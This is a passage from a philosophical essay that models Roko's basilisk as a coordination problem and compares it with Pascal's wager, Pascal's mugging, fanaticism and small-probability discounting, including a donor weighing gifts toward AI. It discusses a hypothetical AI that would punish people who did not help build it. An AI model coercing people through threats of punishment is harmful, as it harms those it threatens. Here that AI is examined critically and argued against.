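Builders could also design an AI to favour them. Its motive would then come from its programming, and they could test for it before launch, if they knew how. Someone who feared that a rival group would build an AI to serve only that group might join a competing project for protection. Armies and companies race each other for the same reason. But if the builders wanted the AI to benefit everyone equally, as Roko's AI was supposed to do apart from its punishments, a donor would get no more than anyone else, and R would be zero.

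People could in principle build an AI to punish everyone who hadn't helped them. But they could only frighten others into helping by announcing the plan while the police could still arrest the planners.

### When the threat depends on how many people believe it

Fear of the basilisk might make it likelier to exist, by making people help. A simple model shows when that process could start.

Suppose N people could help, n of them do, and the AI's chance of existing is p = n/N. One person's decision changes p by only 1/N, which is small enough to ignore for now. Helping pays when (n/N)(R + D) is greater than c, or when

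n > cN/(R + D).

With 10,000 people, a cost of 1, and a reward and punishment that add up to 20, the tipping point is 500 people.

| People who help | Chance that the AI exists | Expected reward plus punishment avoided | Net gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | −1 |
| 200 | 2% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 500 | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 | +1 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 20 | +19 |

If 200 people are helping, each would do better to stop, and the number falls to zero. Nobody then has a reason to start, and there will be no AI to carry out the threat. If 1,000 are helping, others have a reason to join until all 10,000 are helping. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what people expect one another to do.

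Bensinger quotes a website that took Roko to mean that everyone should work to appease the AI, even with no idea whether it will ever exist, because the consequences of defying it would be so terrible. On that reading, any probability above zero is enough to justify this work. But in this model the probability depends on how many people act on the threat. It is zero if everyone ignores the threat, and it stays below the tipping point if fewer than 500 people act on it.

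A larger punishment lowers the tipping point, but if helpers get no reward, a situation in which nobody helps is stable however large the punishment is. When nobody else is helping, the AI can exist only if the first person helps, so she can avoid punishment by staying out.

That stability is fragile when the punishment is enormous. One other helper gives the AI a 1 in 10,000 chance of existing, so if D is a million times what she would lose by helping, everyone who stays out faces an expected punishment 100 times that loss. She would then have a reason to help if she thought there was more than a 1% chance that one other person would. The model is a good answer to threats of moderate size, but with unlimited ones she also has to decide how much weight to give tiny probabilities, as in Pascal's wager.

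A reward and a punishment of the same size have the same tipping point but very different results. If the AI gives each helper 20 and punishes nobody, everyone gains 19 when all of them help. If it only punishes, everyone who helps loses 1 to avoid punishment by an AI that wouldn't exist without them, and they would all have been better off if nobody had helped. In this model, a person who expects the others to ignore the AI gains nothing by helping it, so people can keep it from existing without making any sacrifice. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma (the standard name for the choice facing the two identical programs), to which a commenter on LessWrong compares an AI that both rewards and punishes. In that dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

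Companies are trying to build advanced AI for ordinary reasons, so there would still be some chance of a punishing AI if frightened people stayed out. If there is a 43% chance of advanced AI and a 5% chance that it would reward and punish as described, the starting probability is 2.15%. If fear can add only to the remaining probability, the tipping point falls from 500 people to about 290. The tipping point disappears if the starting probability is above 5%, which would require at least a 12% chance that an AI built for profit would punish people who hadn't helped. The objections about motive and knowledge are reasons to think that chance is far lower.

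Opponents raise the tipping point. If 1,000 opponents each cancel out the work of one helper, it takes 1,500 helpers instead of 500 to reach a probability of 5%. Threats of torture would probably create opponents faster than helpers. The commenter who warned Roko about the mob expected this.

### Harm to other people

All these figures assume that she cares only about herself. If she also cares about other people and the AI would harm them, she has to count her own effect on p, even though it is only one in 10,000. Suppose everybody else is already helping, so that her net gain from joining is 19, and she cares about strangers as much as herself. She should still refuse if the total harm to others is more than 190,000 times what helping costs her. If helping costs her $10,000, that threshold is about 24 cents for each of the world's 8 billion people. If she gives each stranger only 1% of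 the weight she gives herself, the threshold rises to about $24 each.

A smaller harm would raise the tipping point but not rule out helping. If the total harm is 100,000 times her cost, her own effect on p harms her by 10 times her cost, so the expected reward and punishment have to be worth more than 11 times her cost. She should then help only if more than 5,500 others do.

Roko's AI was otherwise benevolent, so it might benefit most people even after counting the suffering of those it punished. An altruist would then have a reason to help without any threat. But she would have a better reason to support an AI that brought the same benefits and punished nobody. Roko wanted designers to give the AI a goal that ruled out such punishments. Yudkowsky said that if he had expected a particular design to torture people who hadn't helped, he would have built a different AI.

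## Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If an AI could punish people without limit, even a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody builds it would matter to a person who maximises expected value. So would the same chance of an AI that did unlimited good. The 40-year-old can multiply a tiny probability by a vast benefit and get a higher expected value than any other use of her savings would have. She then has to decide whether that is a reason to give.

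### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal made the classic argument of this kind in his *Pensées* (1670). If God exists and gives believers eternal happiness, belief has infinite value. Multiplying infinity by any probability above zero still gives infinity, while a religious life requires giving up only a finite amount. Belief is therefore the better bet whether the probability that God exists is 50% or one in a trillion. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* discusses how older religious arguments influenced Roko's basilisk.

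Pascal's wager supports many other strategies as strongly as it supports belief. Someone who tosses a coin and takes up religion only if it lands heads has half the believer's chance of heaven, but half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as belief. Remaining an atheist with a one-in-a-million chance of converting later also has the same expected value.

There are also many possible gods, and some might punish people for believing in the wrong one. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. If he has any chance of existing, belief and disbelief both have infinite expected value, so we can't use expected value to choose between them. The rival AI that punishes the basilisk's helpers raises the same objection with finite stakes.

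The many-gods objection defeats the simple argument for any one religion, but the gods may not cancel out. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that it would be suspiciously convenient if the probabilities matched exactly in every case. If one act has a two-in-a-million chance of an infinite reward and another has a one-in-a-million chance of the same reward, the first looks better, even though both have infinite expected value. A person who believes in infinite payoffs might therefore still have to spend her life looking for whatever act has slightly better odds.

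### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's own example works without an infinite payoff. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless paid five dollars. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that used a formal version of Occam's razor, in which each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability. Because an enormous number can have a very short description, the number of victims can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

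*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has such powers and would keep any promise he made. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, compared with the one he would lose, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

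Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal reasons more sensibly when he turns down ordinary money. He thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will return with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he will return with 20,000. He could likewise give larger magical promises lower probabilities. If the probability falls more than tenfold whenever the promise grows tenfold, larger promises have lower expected value. His mistake may have been to give every promise the same probability, regardless of its size.

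This reply works only if he is certain that the probability keeps falling that fast. If he gives even a one-in-a-million chance to a theory on which it levels off, a large enough promise will be attractive again. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and they discuss how far this would help him avoid future muggings.

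### How a one-in-a-trillion chance can dominate

The same problem can arise without a mugger. If Earth could support 8 billion people at a time for another billion years, and each person lived 80 years, there would be 100 quadrillion future lives. If the 40-year-old's $10,000 had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing human extinction by making AI safer, it would save 100,000 lives in expectation.

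*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) assumes for simplicity that $2,000 given to a malaria charity is certain to save one life. At that price, the donor's $10,000 would save five. The AI gift appears 20,000 times better, and it would still be the better choice if its chance of success were one in 10 quadrillion. But if she makes it, five people she could have saved will die, and she will almost certainly have achieved nothing.

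The result depends on counting people who don't exist yet. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, a successful launch extends the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. A one-in-a-trillion chance of that gain for all 8 billion people now alive is worth about 11 expected years of life. Saving five children who would each live another 60 years is worth 300 years, so on a person-affecting view she should give to the malaria charity.

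### Accepting the long shot

Wilkinson defends what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, having that probability of some larger good would be better. In his main example, a donor chooses between the malaria charity and research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

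Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson answers that people judge probabilities badly. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. This is a reason to distrust strong feelings about tiny odds, but it doesn't show that the fanatical answer is right. His argument for fanaticism is based on what people have to give up if they reject it.

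*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) gives the clearest illustration. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of living another 10^50,000 years, and he dies that night.

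It is hard to believe he was right to make every trade, but it is also hard to say which one he should have refused, because each was an improvement at almost no loss. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory approves of the whole series. A timid theory rejects some trade, however large the prize. A non-transitive theory approves of each trade but still ranks the last ticket below the first, so the man might pay to get his first ticket back and start again. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) similarly argues that rejecting fanaticism in full generality means giving up at least one of three plausible principles, such as the rule that preferences shouldn't run in a circle.

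Recklessness has problems besides the lost year of life. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. If she maximizes expected value, she should therefore give back any prize she wins, even 1,024 units, for another game in which she has an even chance of winning only 2. Beckstead and Thomas show that all reckless theories face a version of this problem, including those that don't use expected value.

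Fanaticism also leads back to Pascal's original wager. If a fanatic prefers some tiny chance of a very long life to any guaranteed number of years, she must prefer the same chance of an eternal life even more. Any chance of infinite value, however small, then outweighs all the finite benefits of AI. A fanatical donor should therefore choose the act most likely to lead to something infinite, which may have nothing to do with AI.

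### Ignoring very small probabilities

An obvious defence against Pascal's mugging is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has revived the idea under the name Nicolausian discounting.

The rule can't be right in its simplest form. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. Suppose the largest prize is $10 million and the cutoff is one in a million. The average prize is about $5 million, so the game is worth playing. But each prize has only about a one in 10 million chance, so someone following the rule would ignore them all. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that the rule needs some procedure for recognising harmless cases like this one, but that some procedures bring back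 the fanatical verdicts.

Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, which ignores only extreme prizes. A prize counts as extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the cutoff. In Pruss's game, this version ignores only about ten prizes at each end.

The cutoff rule still has problems, as the dying man's case shows. With a cutoff of one in a million, he should make 13,808 trades and refuse the next, though it is as good a bargain as the others. By then he has given up a certain year of life for a chance of about one in a million, which is what the cutoff was supposed to prevent. Near the cutoff, the rule also makes tiny differences in probability matter more than any difference in the prize. For example, a chance of saving one life that is slightly above the cutoff counts as better than a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is slightly below it.

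Probabilities can also cross the cutoff as events unfold. Suppose a ticket wins a fortune only if it comes up in two draws, with chances of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Its overall chance is one in 10 million, and an owner who ignores chances that small would sell it for a cent. If it comes up in the first draw, its chance rises to one in 10,000, and she would pay a great deal to get it back. She could have foreseen this when she sold it. Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that a trader can exploit people who discount small probabilities by making a series of offers that leaves them worse off.

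### A ceiling on value

A person can also maximize ordinary expected value but deny that value grows without limit. Suppose that the value of t extra years of life is 1 − e^(−t/1000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. The dying man should then stop after four trades, with a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years. The mugger fails too, because nothing he promises can be worth more than 1.

Valuing extra years progressively less isn't enough to stop a tiny chance of an enormously long life from outweighing a guaranteed life. In Bostrom's 2026 paper, the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, which has no upper limit. At a one-in-a-trillion chance, the prize would just have to be about 10^16 times as long as the guaranteed life, instead of the 10^12 times required if every year counted equally.

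A real ceiling on value leads to strange choices even at ordinary odds. If 10 billion happy years are already close to the maximum, a person with a 50% chance of getting them should refuse to trade it for a 50% chance of 10^80 happy years if losing would then mean one extra second of misery.

For an altruist, the ceiling would apply to the value of the whole world, so the value of helping someone would depend on how well other lives have gone. If enough people had flourished in distant galaxies or in ancient Egypt, the world might already be near its maximum, and ending extreme poverty would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe, and Wilkinson makes a similar objection to every view that rejects fanaticism. A ceiling may be plausible for what a person wants from her own life, but much less so for the number of other people she could help.

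### A million people who each ignore their own effect

Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff works worst when many people have to act together. Suppose a project would save 1,000 lives, and is equally likely to need any number of $1 contributions from one to a million. Each of a million potential donors then has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it succeeds. If they all contribute, they save 1,000 lives for at most $1,000 each. If they all ignore chances below one in 100,000, nobody contributes and 1,000 people die.

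Kosonen discusses this problem in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*. An online *Summary* of the paper gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth and many cheap defences, each of which will probably fail. Launching a million independent defences, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of working, would have a 99.995% chance of success, but people who ignored chances below one in 10,000 would launch none of them.

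Small risks also add up for one person over time. If a car journey without a seat belt carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, someone who ignores that risk on each of 50,000 journeys runs a total risk of about 5%.

A defender of the cutoff could apply it to what the whole group would achieve instead of to each member's effect. This gives the right answer in both examples, and we could still refuse the mugger, since even a million victims together would have only a one in 10 quadrillion chance of getting anything. But the 40-year-old chooses only for herself. If the others have already decided to stay out, this rule would require her to contribute to a success that isn't going to happen.

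### A small chance of AI and a small chance of mattering

Two probabilities in her decision might be tiny: the chance that anybody creates advanced AI and the chance that her help changes whether they do.

The first probability isn't tiny on any of the forecasts in the earlier table, which gave her a 28% to 82% chance of living to see it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* says people misuse the term for any case with high stakes, whatever the probability. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, and that most people who work on AI safety think the risks they are trying to reduce are much larger.

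These points don't settle her case, because the shared benefit depends on how much she changes the probability. A $10,000 gift changes it by one in 460 million under Cotton-Barratt's rule, and by one in 10 billion if the spending needed is equally likely to be any amount up to $100 trillion.

Still, her gift differs from Pascal handing over his wallet, because the effects of many such gifts would add up. Under the second estimate, 100 million gifts of $10,000 would raise the chance of success by one percentage point, and a billion would raise it by ten. If a billion people paid the mugger, almost certainly none of them would get anything, because every payment depends on the same unlikely claim that he has magic powers. The case for her gift also rests on evidence about how research responds to money, whereas the mugger can increase his promise just by naming a larger number.

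AI projects that are probably impossible are more like the mugger. The search model's formula, (q − p)ε, gives almost no effect when p is low because q is low, and extra donors would mostly fund a project that fails anyway. The basilisk also resembles a mugging, because how much a reward or punishment should count depends on a probability for which there is hardly any evidence, and anybody can imagine a worse punishment.

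Some objections to the mugging also apply to her gift. Her $10,000 will almost certainly change nothing, so if she objects to wasting money on near-certain failure, she should object to both. A plausible causal story isn't a full defence of the gift, because a mugger can offer one too. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer in a quiet pub and appeals only to realistic estimates of how everyday acts might affect humanity's long-term future.

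A single cutoff separates the two cases only by luck. It must lie somewhere between the one in 10 quadrillion chance offered by Bostrom's mugger, which it should reject, and the one in 10 billion chance from her gift, which it should allow. One in a trillion would work. But a $50 gift to the same organisation has a chance of one in 2 trillion, so under that cutoff 200 people who gave $50 each would have no reason to give, while one person who gave $10,000 would.

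### Leben's wager about AI

Leben applies Pascal's reasoning to the choice between building AI and never building it. He starts with the argument that if AI might destroy humanity, and this would be an infinite loss, then no finite benefit can justify the risk. To exclude far-fetched dangers, he counts a catastrophe only if its probability passes some threshold. He suggests that an AI catastrophe may pass it, unlike the black hole that a German chemist feared the Large Hadron Collider would create.

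Leben then points out that people might also die out because they had never built AI, if nothing else could have saved them from some other threat. He calls this Catastrophe β, and uses Catastrophe α for extinction caused by AI. If both are plausible, he argues, the two infinite losses cancel out, leaving only finite considerations, such as an end to poverty and disease, which favour building AI.

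Infinite quantities don't cancel like this. Imagine infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If everyone after number 5 leaves, infinitely many people leave and five remain. If only the even-numbered people leave, infinitely many leave and infinitely many remain. Infinity minus infinity therefore has no fixed answer. In Leben's case, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, and adding the value of ending poverty to one of them doesn't change that.

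Gains and losses may not cancel out even when they are perfectly symmetric. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), describes a gamble called the Agnesi game, whose possible results are all finite and symmetric around zero. Very large results are likely enough that the gains have an infinite expected value and the losses an infinitely negative one, so the expected value of the whole game is undefined rather than zero. He argues that the value of humanity's future may follow a similar distribution. If so, expected value theory alone couldn't rank any two acts, though he thinks a stronger theory might.

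Leben's method also ignores how likely each catastrophe is once both are plausible. The table compares it with a method that treats the two as equally bad and whose first step is to find the option with the lower risk.

| Chance of extinction if people build AI | Chance of extinction if they never do | Leben's method | Lower risk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | Build | Don't build |
| 10% | 10% | Build | Build, for the finite benefits |
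| 1% | 50% | Build | Build |

The same comparison works with finite losses. Let L be the loss from extinction, G the finite benefit of AI, and p_α and p_β the chances of the two catastrophes. Ignoring the small chance of losing G itself, building is better if

(p_β − p_α)L + G > 0.

If L is 1,000 times G, the finite benefits can change which option is better only when the two probabilities are within 0.1 percentage points of each other. This margin shrinks as L grows. Someone who thinks extinction is almost infinitely bad should therefore care almost entirely about which option makes it less likely.

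Calling both losses infinite also hides a difference in timing. Leben's example of a threat that only AI could overcome comes from an Isaac Asimov story about the death of the universe. If that were the only threat, people without AI would have billions of years before it killed them, whereas an AI catastrophe could happen this century. They could also put off building AI until it was safer, which isn't an option if the only choices are to build it or never build it.

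For the 40-year-old, the same comparison determines whether a gift that makes AI more likely does good or harm. Her tiny influence multiplies the left-hand side of the inequality without changing its sign. If building AI is the riskier option, a gift with a one in 10 billion chance of bringing it about has a negative expected value, which becomes more negative as the stakes grow.

### Estimates that are hard to tell from zero

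Pascal has no way to check his figure of one in 10 quadrillion. If he had chosen a number 1,000 times smaller, which would have felt much the same to him, the mugger's offer would have been worth a tenth of a day, so he should have kept his wallet.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* distinguishes low chances in the world from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about what the world is like. A ticket in a fair lottery with a billion tickets has a low chance of winning, and a person can know exactly what that chance is. Pascal's low degree of belief in the mugger's powers reflects uncertainty about the world. Someone could round such guesses down to zero and still take known lottery odds seriously. The 40-year-old's chance of making a difference is somewhere in between, since she knows roughly how much the world spends on AI but not how much it needs to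 spend.

She may not know whether her effect is good or bad. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that typing a random string of letters could conceivably cause a disaster in some world outside ours, but might just as well prevent one. The commenter had no evidence for either, so it made sense to treat the two chances as equal and keep typing. The mugger's threat is less symmetrical. Another commenter replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and a third argued that someone with such an obvious motive to lie deserves no such trust.

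When the stakes are vast, she can ignore her chances of helping and of harming only if they are almost exactly equal. With 100 quadrillion future lives at stake, a difference of one in 10 quadrillion between those chances is worth 10 lives, twice as many as the malaria charity would save with her money.

Being unable to compare two chances is also different from judging them equal. Suppose she is choosing between two AI organisations and can't say which would do more good. If she thought they were equally good, saving $10 on one of the donations would be enough to make her choose it. If she is still undecided, she hasn't judged the two equal, and she can't subtract one from the other.

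She is in this position with faster AI, because she has specific reasons to expect both benefits and harm. Suppose she thinks a gift that speeds up AI has between one and four chances in 10 billion of preventing a catastrophe, and between one and four in 10 billion of causing one. Her net effect could be anything from three in 10 billion for the worse to three in 10 billion for the better. A larger estimate of the number of future lives would increase the expected harm and the expected benefit at the two ends of that range equally. She could learn which end is more likely by finding out whether the organisation would delay a launch to finish its safety work.
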